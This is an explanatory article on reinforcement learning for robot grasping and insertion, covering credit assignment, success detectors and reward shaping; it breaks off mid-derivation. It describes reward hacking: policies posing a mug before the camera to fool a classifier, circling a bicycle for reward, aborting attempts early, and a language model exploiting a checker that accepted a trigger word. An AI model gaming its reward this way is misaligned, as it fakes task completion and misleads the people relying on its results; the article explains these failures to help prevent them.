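# Learning from Physical Outcomes in Robotics: Reward Design, Credit Assignment and Reward Hacking

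## Rewards, returns and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour so that actions that score well become more likely. In robotics the result is physical, such as whether a gripper is holding a cup or a drawer is open. Engineers use reinforcement learning when they can recognise a good result more easily than they can program the movements that lead to it.

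A robot may make thousands of small movements during a household task but often receives a reward only once, at the end. The credit assignment problem is to determine which movements contributed to that reward. The reward is also only an approximate measure of what the designer wanted, so robots sometimes obtain it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### A grasp in 20 decisions

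Suppose a robot arm can make at most 20 decisions while trying to pick up a mug from a table. It gets feedback only when the attempt ends, as a signal indicating whether the gripper holds the mug. QT-Opt, a grasping system that Google built in 2018, faced nearly the same task. Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process.

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at decision $t$, where $t$ runs from 0 to at most 19. It must include everything about the past that affects the future. Here that means the positions of the mug, arm and fingers, and the number of decisions remaining, because a gripper ten centimetres from the mug is much less likely to succeed with one decision left than with ten.

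An *action* $a_t$ is what the arm does at that decision, such as moving the gripper down two centimetres or closing the fingers. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained real arms on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. The states combined camera images with the robot's readings of its own position, and a typical action set the gripper's velocity.

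The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. A neural network usually computes it, and learning changes the network's weights. Some randomness is useful during training, since an arm that always took the same action in a given state would never discover an alternative.

An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the first state to the last decision $T$:

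$$s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, r_T$$

Each $r_t$ is a *reward*, the number that follows action $a_t$. The mug task has a sparse reward, where $r_T = 1$ if the gripper holds the mug at the end and 0 if not, and every earlier reward is 0. A dense reward function might give a small positive reward for each centimetre the gripper moves closer to the mug.

The *return* adds up the rewards from a given decision to the end of the episode:

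$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If $\gamma = 1$, every successful attempt has a return of 1, so a quick grasp scores no higher than a slow one. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the return from the start is 0.63 if the grasp succeeds on the tenth decision and 0.38 if it succeeds on the twentieth. If $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so the robot could learn nothing about any decision before the last.

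The goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return. Because the reward for the mug is either 1 or 0, the expected return without discounting is the probability of success. Luo and colleagues used this kind of reward and describe their objective as maximizing the probability of success, though with any discounting, faster successes also have a higher return.

The *value function* is the return to expect from a state if the robot keeps following its present policy:

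$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen next. For the mug, again without discounting, $V$ is the share of attempts that would end in success from this point on. The *Q-function* fixes the next action as well:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

It is the success rate if the arm does $a$ now and then goes back to its usual behaviour. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

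$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the gripper is above the mug with eight decisions left. The policy goes straight down 60 per cent of the time and turns the wrist first the other 40 per cent. Going straight down succeeds half the time, so its Q-value is 0.5, while turning first has a Q-value of 0.9. The value of the state is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The advantage is −0.16 for going straight down and +0.24 for turning first, so training should make the turn more common. Half of the attempts with the worse action still succeed, so a success does not show that every decision leading to it was good.

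### Demonstrations, preferences and outcomes

A robot can also learn from demonstrations, without any reward. A person operates the arm by remote control, software records the camera images and the person's commands, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the command that went with each image. This avoids the credit assignment problem, because every decision has its own correct answer. Collecting the demonstrations takes a lot of labour. For RT-2, a robot model that Google announced in 2023, workers steered 13 robots through tasks such as opening drawers more than 130,000 times over 17 months, according to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. A policy that copies its operators is also unlikely to become faster or more reliable than they are.

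A human preference is a person's judgement about which of two attempts is better. A model trained on many of these judgements can assign higher scores to behaviour that people favour. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this method.

An outcome reward depends on what the robot's actions did to the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) contrast such rewards with what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that a system trained on these scores cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. For example, a grasp that looks clumsy but holds would score badly, and the robot would learn to avoid it. The essay is a manifesto and reports no experiment on this point, but its reasoning is convincing for grasping.

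People can still report the outcome. In Silver and Sutton's example, a user tells an assistant whether a cake tasted good. The user has eaten the cake, so the report measures a consequence of the recipe. Similarly, a person who marks a robot's attempt as a success or failure is labeling an outcome rather than stating a preference. In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), such labels determine the reward.

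The distinction is less clear when a person compares two finished attempts. That person has also seen the consequences, so the comparison is not prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense. But it only ranks the attempts and doesn't show whether either succeeded. The mug may have ended up on the floor in both.

### Who or what earned the success

Learning from an outcome label requires working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome. This is the credit assignment problem, which demonstrations avoid. Suppose the arm lifts the mug on its twentieth decision. The sixth decision may have made the grasp possible by lining the fingers up with the handle. The ninth may have knocked the mug sideways, and the tenth may have corrected the mistake. All of these decisions receive the same final label of 1.

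The name "credit assignment problem" goes back to Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of how computers might solve really difficult problems. Minsky had programs for chess and checkers in mind, where the result of a game is clear but depends on an enormous number of internal choices. He asked whether each decision could simply receive a millionth of the credit if a success involved a million of them. He thought this worked only where the parts contributed more or less independently, and that systems built that way were weak problem solvers.

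Minsky's cautionary example was a program-writing machine by R. M. Friedberg. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and made instructions from successful programs more likely to be used again. On very simple problems, it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to credit assignment, since an instruction has merit only as part of a working group. A robot's actions depend on each other in the same way. For example, closing the fingers helps only once they surround the mug.

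Minsky's remedies have lasted well. He wanted programs to receive reinforcement for partial goals and to face problems in order of increasing difficulty. He also described a device that would learn which signals tend to precede a reward and then issue its own reinforcement, much as a value function does now. He warned that such a system's values might drift away from anything useful.

Later researchers have restated the problem in slightly different ways. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects several versions. Some concern how relevant past decisions were to an outcome, and others concern how much an action influences future rewards. The survey itself defines the problem as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters because an algorithm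 with unlimited attempts could average out the effects of luck.

An action can also have a high value without influencing the outcome. In a toy problem from the survey, an agent makes a series of choices, but only the first determines whether it reaches the reward. After a correct first choice, every later action has a high Q-value even though none of them affects the outcome. The advantage is zero for all these later actions, so it correctly measures their lack of influence.

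The discussion so far concerns credit over time. Dividing credit among the parts of a system is a separate problem, which researchers call structural credit assignment. Once an algorithm has identified the wrist turn at decision 12 as worth reinforcing, it must still determine which of the policy network's millions of weights to change, and by how much. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, does this by calculating how each weight affects the output. Structural credit assignment also includes working out which arm should get the credit when two arms fold a shirt together. Minsky's examples covered both problems, using moves in a game for credit over time and instructions at fixed places in a program for structural credit. Work on robot rewards mostly concerns credit over time, for which temporal-difference learning is the classic approach.

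A reward signal can also carry too little information. Minsky quoted his colleague Allen Newell's doubt that a bare win, loss or draw carried enough information for a program to learn a game in any practical amount of time. This proved too pessimistic for board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the results of games against itself, though it could play millions of them. The doubt still applies to long manipulation tasks. *ARM* (2026), a paper on reward models for such tasks, describes a trade-off in which success-or-failure rewards are easy to specify but often keep training from converging, while denser rewards help with credit assignment but are hard to design.

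### What changes on a physical robot

A rough calculation shows how long it can take to judge a single decision. Suppose turning the wrist first would raise the arm's overall success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. For that gap to reach twice its standard error, the arm needs about 200 attempts with the turn and 200 without. At half a minute each, including the time to put the mug back, that is more than three hours for one decision out of 20. Learning algorithms do better than this because they vary many decisions in the same attempts, but they are still limited by how slowly robots collect attempts. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that Silver and Sutton discuss, generated a hundred million formal proofs in training, whereas the demonstrations used to train RT-2 were collected at a rate of about 590 per robot per month.

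During trial and error, an arm making random movements can also hit the table, itself or a bystander, and its motors and fingers wear with repeated attempts. Luo and colleagues placed a separate low-level controller beneath the policy so that the arm could explore with random actions without doing harm when it touched objects. Building such a controller takes engineering work before any learning starts.

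After each episode, somebody has to put the mug back. If it rolls off the table, training stops until a person or another robot retrieves it. If it always returns to the same spot, the policy may learn to grasp only from there. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting each episode with the gripper in a random position. The policy received the gripper's position relative to that starting point and gave each movement relative to the gripper's current position, so varying the start had much the same effect as moving the target.

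The definitions above also assumed that the state contains the mug's exact position. A real robot has only its sensor readings, and the gripper may hide the mug from the camera during the grasp. Pignatelli and colleagues formalize this as a partially observable process, in which the policy must choose actions based on a history of observations because a single observation is not enough. Sensing errors can also make the reward wrong. Luo and colleagues used a trained classifier to provide the reward, and a classifier that mistakes a slipping mug for a firm grasp rewards the policy for a bad grasp.

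### Starting from a pretrained policy, or in a simulator

If the arm begins with random movements, it may never lift the mug. Every return is then 0, so no decision looks better than any other. Many recent systems therefore begin with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that outputs actions based on camera images and a written instruction. Developers build a VLA by fine-tuning a model, already trained on images and text from the web, on robot data, so it may succeed some of the time before reinforcement learning begins.

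Lee describes RT-2, the first model to be called a VLA. It received an image and a request, and output a string of numbers that set the gripper's target position, angle and how far it should open. After the robot moved a few inches, the model received a new image and the process repeated, often dozens of times per task. Newer VLAs such as the π0 family output action chunks, which are short sequences of movements that the model chooses together.

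General-purpose models have begun to do some of the same work. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to a simulated housework competition, used an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent could solve some tasks that the team's own VLA could not. However, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that the reliability of such models as direct controllers still varies from task to task.

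Training in simulation is the other common way to get more attempts. A physics simulator can run many copies of the arm at once and provides the mug's exact position. No hardware can break, and each episode can start from any arrangement of the scene. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the range of starting states mattered more to success than the shaping of the reward, although the reward already included several dense terms.

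Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* predicts that the whole field will settle on large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulators. Silver and Sutton are more guarded about simulation. They say that earlier agents trained in simulation mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. A simulated mug also has only the friction and weight that a programmer gave it, so a grasp that holds in simulation can slip on a real mug.

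## Measuring what an action achieved

A simulator can check a result directly from the object positions it stores. A real robot has to rely on cameras, other sensors or people, all of which sometimes get the result wrong.

### Exact positions, in a simulator and in a laboratory

In simulation, a success test for lifting a mug can be one line of code that compares the mug's height with a threshold. The test takes almost no compute, and the simulator provides the exact height. The rule can still be wrong, because a mug balanced on top of the closed fingers would also pass, even though the gripper hasn't grasped it.

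Exact positions also make dense rewards easy to write. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, give an example for a simulated arm that pushes a block to a goal:

$$r = -0.2\,\lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{arm}} \rVert - \lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

The first term rewards moving the arm towards the block, and the second rewards moving the block towards the goal. The formula needs the block's position, which a real robot usually doesn't have.

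Motion capture can measure an object's position by using cameras around the workspace to track markers on the object. Somebody has to calibrate the cameras and put markers on every object, and the gripper may hide the markers during a grasp. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) list other instruments that researchers have installed for single tasks, such as thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to detect a door's movement. They regard the need for different equipment for each new task as a serious bottleneck.

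### The gripper's own readings

The easiest measurements to get on a real arm come from the gripper. Many grippers already report how far apart their fingers are and how hard they press. If the fingers stop before they close fully, something is probably between them. But a sheet of paper gives almost the same reading as an empty gripper, and fingers jammed against the side of a bin can give a reading similar to a grasp.

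The gripper's position is just as easy to read, but it is a poor measure of what happened to the object. Singh and colleagues tried to train an arm to drape a cloth over a box by rewarding it for bringing the gripper close to a target position. The arm learned to move to the target in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

Force readings made one of the first large grasping datasets possible. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot make about 50,000 grasp attempts over 700 hours. In a random trial, the software picked a point near an object and an angle for the gripper. The gripper closed at that point and rose 20 centimetres, and its force sensor reading determined whether the attempt counted as a success. People only switched the robot on and placed objects on the table.

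Of the random grasps, 8 per cent succeeded. Pinto and Gupta trained a neural network on the results to predict which of 18 gripper angles would work for a small patch of the camera image. They then used the network to select further grasps, 38 per cent of which succeeded. The new data included many places where the network had wrongly predicted that a grasp would work. About 2,000 of these grasps improved its accuracy more than 20,000 random ones had.

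In the final tests, the robot lifted new objects in 66 per cent of attempts and familiar objects in 73 per cent. Some objects slipped out after a grasp that had seemed successful, so whether an attempt is labelled a success depends on when the robot takes the reading. Each attempt involved only one choice of place and angle, so there was no sequence of decisions to divide the credit among.

Weight is another possible signal. A scale under a bin can detect when something has been removed, and a force sensor in the wrist can detect the weight of what the hand is carrying. A bin scale is simple to install but cannot distinguish a held object from one that fell on the floor. A wrist sensor also picks up forces from the arm's own movement, so the arm should hold still during the measurement. Both sensors can miss very light objects. Weight had an unintended effect in *AutoDex* (Choi, Kim and colleagues,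 2026), where the arm's collision detector gave false alarms partly because a held object acts as a constant external load.

### Comparing two images

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes in an appendix how a robot checked its grasps with an ordinary camera. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and the camera photographed the bin. The robot then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and the camera took a second picture. The two pictures should match if the gripper had been empty, but some pixels would change if it had dropped an object. The software subtracted one image from the other and recorded a success if the difference exceeded a threshold. Dropping the object also put it back for the next attempt.

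The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a set height at the end of the episode, and 0 otherwise. Each step before the end incurred a penalty of 0.05, with a limit of 20 steps. Without discounting, a successful grasp on the tenth step scored 0.55 and one on the twentieth scored 0.05. In a comparison using only camera images as input, this penalty raised the success rate from 53 to 63 per cent. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, which also favours speed, reduced the success rate to 28 per cent.

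Seven robot arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, in about 800 robot hours. Random movements almost never earned a reward, so a scripted routine that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time collected the first data. The learned policy took over once it succeeded 50 per cent of the time. A policy trained only on the stored attempts succeeded 87 per cent of the time on objects that were not used in training. Training on a further 28,000 grasps, collected while the policy was still learning, raised this to 96 per cent. An earlier system that considered only the next grasp succeeded 78 per cent of the time in the same test.

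The policy also learned behaviour that nobody had programmed. When an object began to slip, the gripper could let go and take a better hold. The robot separated blocks that were packed too tightly to grasp, and it knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. In one experiment, people pushed a tennis ball out from between the fingers. QT-Opt still grasped the ball in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the earlier system. The reward depended on the final result, so the policy could use any sequence of movements that achieved it, even if that took a little longer.

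Kalashnikov and colleagues checked 28 attempts that the image test had labelled as failures and found that three had succeeded. They suggest that the test can miss small objects. They checked only apparent failures, so their result does not show how often the test labelled a failed grasp as a success. That error might occur if an object rolled across the bin between the two photographs.

### Self-labelling systems in 2025 and 2026

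The survey *Physical AI* (2026) observes that robots have been best at labelling their own experience when success is easy to detect, which is why the early large datasets focused on grasping. Recent systems use more sensors, so they can apply stricter tests of success.

Choi and colleagues placed a robot hand inside a cell 1.5 metres square and 2.5 metres high, with 20 synchronised cameras. Software combines the views to track the object's position and orientation, even when the fingers hide it from some of the cameras. A grasp succeeds if the object stays at least 5 centimetres above its starting height throughout a three-second hold.

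The cell produced 3,593 labelled attempts with 100 household objects. Collecting 500 attempts took an estimated 0.2 hours of human attention, compared with 9.3 hours when a person controlled the hand remotely. That estimate covers only running the cell, so the time saved also has to justify building and calibrating it. Choi and colleagues then reused the successful grasps in new scenes, where 76 per cent worked, compared with 34 per cent of grasps that had passed only simulated checks. The gap is good evidence for testing grasps on real hardware.

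A robot can also measure how it achieved a result. In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) used a soft toy that makes a noise when squeezed too hard. They used a microphone on the hand to label each grasp as gentle or not. They used a small statistical model to estimate from fingertip positions whether the toy stayed in the hand for four seconds, and people corrected some of the labels.

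The robot made 1,500 attempts in 25 hours. It held the toy in 749 of them, but in 385 of those it squeezed hard enough to set off the noise. If the reward had depended only on holding the toy, all 749 attempts would have received the same reward. The microphone is cheap, but this method works only for objects that make a sound before they break, so it would not work for a strawberry.

### Touch and force

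Many tactile sensors are soft pads with a small camera behind them that records how the pad's surface deforms when it presses against something. This reveals contact that the gripper hides from an outside camera. The pads add hardware to each finger and are hard to simulate. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that simulating accurate contact and detailed touch signals takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) added force and touch terms to the reward for pushing an object, but its simulated touch sensor gave only a yes-or-no reading.

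The simplest tactile reward is a threshold. In *OmniTacTune*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a grasp when the average depth of the dent in the tactile pad exceeded a set value. Small markers in the pad shift sideways under load, and if they moved too far, the robot received a large penalty and reset. These readings measured contact, but an operator still decided whether the robot had completed the task, such as opening a box or plugging in a charger. On four such tasks, 40 to 80 minutes of practice raised success rates from 5–40 per cent to 85–100 per cent. The tactile reward explains only some of this gain, because the policy also received touch as an input and part of the reward came from tracking objects by camera.

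A grasp threshold gives no further guidance once the fingers have closed on the object. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a network to estimate progress from the history of touch. For a successful recording of $T$ steps, the target at step $t$ was $t/T$, so it rose steadily to 1. For a failed recording, the target was always 0. To teach the network that a robot can lose progress, the training data also included successful recordings played forwards and then backwards, with targets that fell during the backward part.

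On a real arm, adding this reward to a person's success labels raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37 to 97 per cent. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg, but by only 10 for inserting it. In a simulated nut-threading task, the learned reward also worked better than a hand-made grasp detector, which couldn't distinguish good threading from bad.

Wu and colleagues needed 40 successful and 40 failed demonstrations for each real task, and every new task requires a new reward model. They scaled each recording by its largest deformation, which helped the reward transfer between objects but removed information about the absolute strength of the contact. This makes the reward badly suited to detecting when a robot squeezes too hard.

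### A person pressing a button

A person can judge almost any visible result with no equipment beyond a button, but has to check every attempt. At five seconds per label, labeling QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps would have taken about 800 hours. People can also miss a failure that the gripper hides, and two people may disagree about whether a shirt is folded well enough.

Human labels are more practical when a robot learns from fewer attempts. Wu and colleagues used them for 180 recorded attempts per real task, and Amin and colleagues used them to train π\*0.6. A person can also label a small set of examples and use a classifier to label the rest.

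### Training a success classifier

A success classifier is a neural network that estimates whether an image shows the finished task. The operator supplies positive images, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and negative images, such as a mug beside the coaster. Training adjusts the network until its output $p(s)$ is close to 1 for the positives and close to 0 for the negatives. The software can then give a reward of 1 whenever $p(s)$ exceeds a threshold, or use $\log p(s)$ as the reward, which often rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal.

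*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) applied the same method as Luo and colleagues to industrial assembly. Its classifier learned from about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images, which an operator labelled by holding a button, and gave a reward only when its output exceeded 0.85. A memory module resting on its slot looks much like one that is fully inserted, and including negative images of such near misses reduced the number of false positives. The method is cheap to install because the robot usually has cameras already, but somebody has to collect and label images for each new task.

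The classifier is reliable only for scenes similar to its training images. The policy visits such scenes at first, but training keeps changing it to get a higher score, which can lead it to unfamiliar scenes. For example, the arm might hold the mug between the camera and the coaster, so that the mug appears to be standing on the coaster. If the negative training examples include no such view, the classifier may count it as a success. The policy is then rewarded for this position, so it repeats it more often and is less likely to learn the real task.

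Training draws the policy toward false positives because it optimizes for high scores. False negatives withhold a reward that the robot should have received, which can slow learning or steer the policy away from a good solution. General reward models that judge many tasks from video are also vulnerable to false positives. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model judging success can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover.

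Fu and colleagues addressed this with a method called VICE, short for variational inverse control with events. The user provides examples of success at the start. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
2. The classifier trains on the user's examples as positives and the policy's states as negatives.
3. The policy trains on the updated classifier's reward.

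If the policy finds a view that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that view enters the next set of negatives, and its score falls because none of the user's positives resemble it. The policy's real successes also enter the negatives, but they do resemble the user's positives, so the classifier cannot lower their score without also getting the positives wrong.

In the original version, the classifier considers an action as well as a state and has a fixed form:

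$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $p_\theta$ is a learned score for success and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action under the current policy. The first term raises the reward for states and actions that resemble success, and subtracting the second raises it for actions the policy rarely takes, so the robot keeps exploring.

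Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. In one, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal three metres away. On average, it finished 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. With a reward based on the exact goal region, which contained no classification errors, it finished 1.61 metres away. They attribute VICE's advantage over the exact reward to VICE's reward rising before the robot reached the goal, whereas the exact reward stayed at 0 until then.

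The original VICE needed too many attempts and too many success images for most real robots. Singh and colleagues adapted it to reuse stored experience and occasionally ask a person whether an image showed success. The system asked at regular intervals, each time showing the recent image with the highest success score. This targeted damaging false positives, which can occur only among high-scoring images. Asking about the images where the classifier was least certain worked less well.

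They tested the method on a real arm, starting from 80 success images per task. The table gives success rates over ten trials for each task.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | VICE with questions | Questions asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 100% | 75 |

Training took about 90 minutes to four hours. Each task had only ten trials, but the fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The mug result shows that VICE's automatic negatives were not always enough with so few positive examples.

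### When most rewards are false

Even a success detector with low error rates can give mostly false rewards when successes are rare. Suppose a new policy makes 1,000 attempts and 2 per cent succeed, and the detector catches 95 per cent of successes but wrongly accepts 5 per cent of failures. It rewards 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. Only 19 of the 68 rewarded attempts, or 28 per cent, succeeded.

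The proportion improves quickly as the policy gets better, with the same detector:

| Real success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 8% | 76 | 46 | 62% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The 8 per cent row is close to the success rate of Pinto and Gupta's random grasps, and the 20 per cent row falls within the range of QT-Opt's scripted routine. Starting with a reasonably good policy therefore makes rewards more likely to be correct as well as more frequent. At a success rate of 2 per cent, the detector could mistake only about 0.2 per cent of failures for successes if 90 per cent of rewards were to be correct.

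Real classifiers can have higher error rates than this example. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains robot policies on imagined attempts generated by a learned model of the robot's surroundings, and uses a classifier to score them. In a check against a simulator, the classifier judged 468 of 500 attempts correctly (93.6 per cent). It accepted 268 of the 276 successes, but also 24 of the 224 failures (11 per cent). Because more than half of the attempts had succeeded, 92 per cent of those it accepted were real successes. If only 2 per cent of attempts succeeded, the same error rates would mean that only 16 per cent of the rewards went to real successes.

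Small test sets can hide this problem. For its real-robot tasks, *GroundedDream* tested each classifier on 15 attempts. Even if all 15 had been failures and the classifier had rejected every one, the result would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 18 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A robot can still learn when some of its rewards are false. If errors occur at random, the average reward in the worked example is $0.05 + 0.90p$, where $p$ is the real success rate, so a policy that succeeds more often still gets a higher reward on average. But the errors make improvement harder to detect. For the gap between success rates of 2 and 10 per cent to reach twice its standard error, each policy needs about 140 attempts, compared with 70 if the rewards had no errors.

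Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random ones. If holding the mug in front of the camera always earns a reward, a policy that does this will earn more than one that properly completes the task half the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of similar errors in language model training, found this difference in experiments. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning or lowered the final result, as long as the checker remained better than chance. But when one checker wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word, the share of correct answers fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

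These experiments did not involve robots, but the failure of Singh and colleagues' fixed classifier fits the same pattern. Measuring the classifier's accuracy before the policy is trained cannot rule out this failure, because the policy may not yet have found the behaviour that the classifier wrongly rewards. Engineers therefore need to check newly rewarded attempts while the robot is learning.

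## Writing a reward function

A success detector can show that a peg is in its hole, but an engineer still has to decide how much reward the robot gets at every other moment of the attempt. That decision affects how quickly the robot learns and which of many possible movements it settles on, and it can result in more reward for giving up than for attempting the task.

### Five rewards for one peg

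Suppose an arm is holding a peg and has 100 steps to push it to the bottom of a hole 3 centimetres deep. The table shows five ways to score the attempt.

| Reward | Behaviour it encourages | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the end if the peg is seated, otherwise 0 | Anything that ends with a seated peg | Speed, force, and how to reach a first success |
| A small cost for every step | Finishing quickly | Force, and whether the attempt ends in success |
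| A cost equal to the distance from the tip to the bottom of the hole | Moving the tip closer | How to get out of a jam |
| Bonuses when the tip is above the hole, inside it and fully seated | The designer's sequence of stages | Whether the robot may repeat a stage |
| A bonus for seating the peg, minus weighted penalties for force, energy and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | Gentle, smooth insertion | How much gentleness is worth |

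The 0-or-1 reward matches the goal exactly, but every attempt scores the same until the first success. A penalty per step favours fast insertion, as QT-Opt's step penalty favoured fast grasps. It can also teach the arm to end attempts early. Suppose seating the peg adds 1 to the return, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends early if the arm exceeds a force limit. A successful attempt of 50 steps returns 0.5, and a failed one of 100 steps returns −1. An arm that succeeds 2 per cent of the time averages −0.97, whereas slamming the peg into the table on the fifth step returns −0.05. Attempting the insertion has a higher average return than slamming the peg only if the success rate is above 63 per cent. One remedy is to deduct the penalties for the unused steps from the return of an aborted attempt.

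Liang and colleagues describe the conventional hand-written reward as a distance term plus a success condition. The distance term guides the arm from the first step, but sometimes leads it to get stuck. Suppose the peg tilts and jams at the rim, 3 centimetres from the bottom, and the arm must back off by 1 centimetre to straighten it. If the penalty for each step is the distance in centimetres, staying jammed for the last 20 steps gives a total penalty of 60. Backing off and reinserting the peg in five steps gives at most 20, so seating it is still the best plan. But backing off increases the penalty at first and helps only if the arm completes the manoeuvre, so an algorithm that tries small variations may never discover it. The distance penalty is also almost the same for a seated peg and one that is a millimetre short, although an electrical connector that far out may not work.

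A robot can increase its reward by repeating a stage that carries a bonus. If the arm receives 1 whenever the tip enters the hole and 5 for seating the peg, moving in and out ten times earns more than finishing. Giving each bonus only once prevents this, but the state must then record which bonuses the robot has already received. Stage bonuses also favour the route the designer had in mind. For example, a bonus for holding the tip above the hole gives no credit for sliding the peg across the surface until it drops in.

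In a weighted sum, the weights set the trade-offs between the terms. Suppose seating a peg earns a reward of 10, and a gentle insertion needs 20 newtons for ten steps. At a penalty of 0.1 per newton per step, the insertion's total penalty is 20, so the best policy leaves the peg outside the hole. At 0.001, the total is only 0.2, but a one-step shove of 200 newtons gets the same penalty. Squaring the force makes the penalty for the shove ten times that for the gentle insertion. The engineer still has to choose a weight, train a policy, watch the result and adjust the weight.

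### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their conclusion that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

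Suppose an agent is ten steps from its goal. It earns 1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for each step away, and 5 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Going straight there earns 15. A loop of four steps towards the goal and four away earns 4 per lap, so four laps earn 16. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't solve the problem, because the straight route then returns about 14 and endless circling about 51.

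Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the original reward plus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For an episode that stops after $N$ steps in state $s_N$, the added terms contribute

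$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last. The robot's actions don't affect the starting potential. If the final potential is 0, shaping therefore changes the return of every attempt from $s_0$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and doesn't change which policy is best.

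Starting the sum from any later state gives the corresponding result for the Q-function and the value function:

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the state's potential from the Q-value of every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The advantage, $Q - V$, is also unchanged because the potential cancels out.

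Klassen's slides prove the result with the Bellman equation, which also covers tasks that never end. Under the best policy, an action's value $Q^*$ equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and regrouping gives

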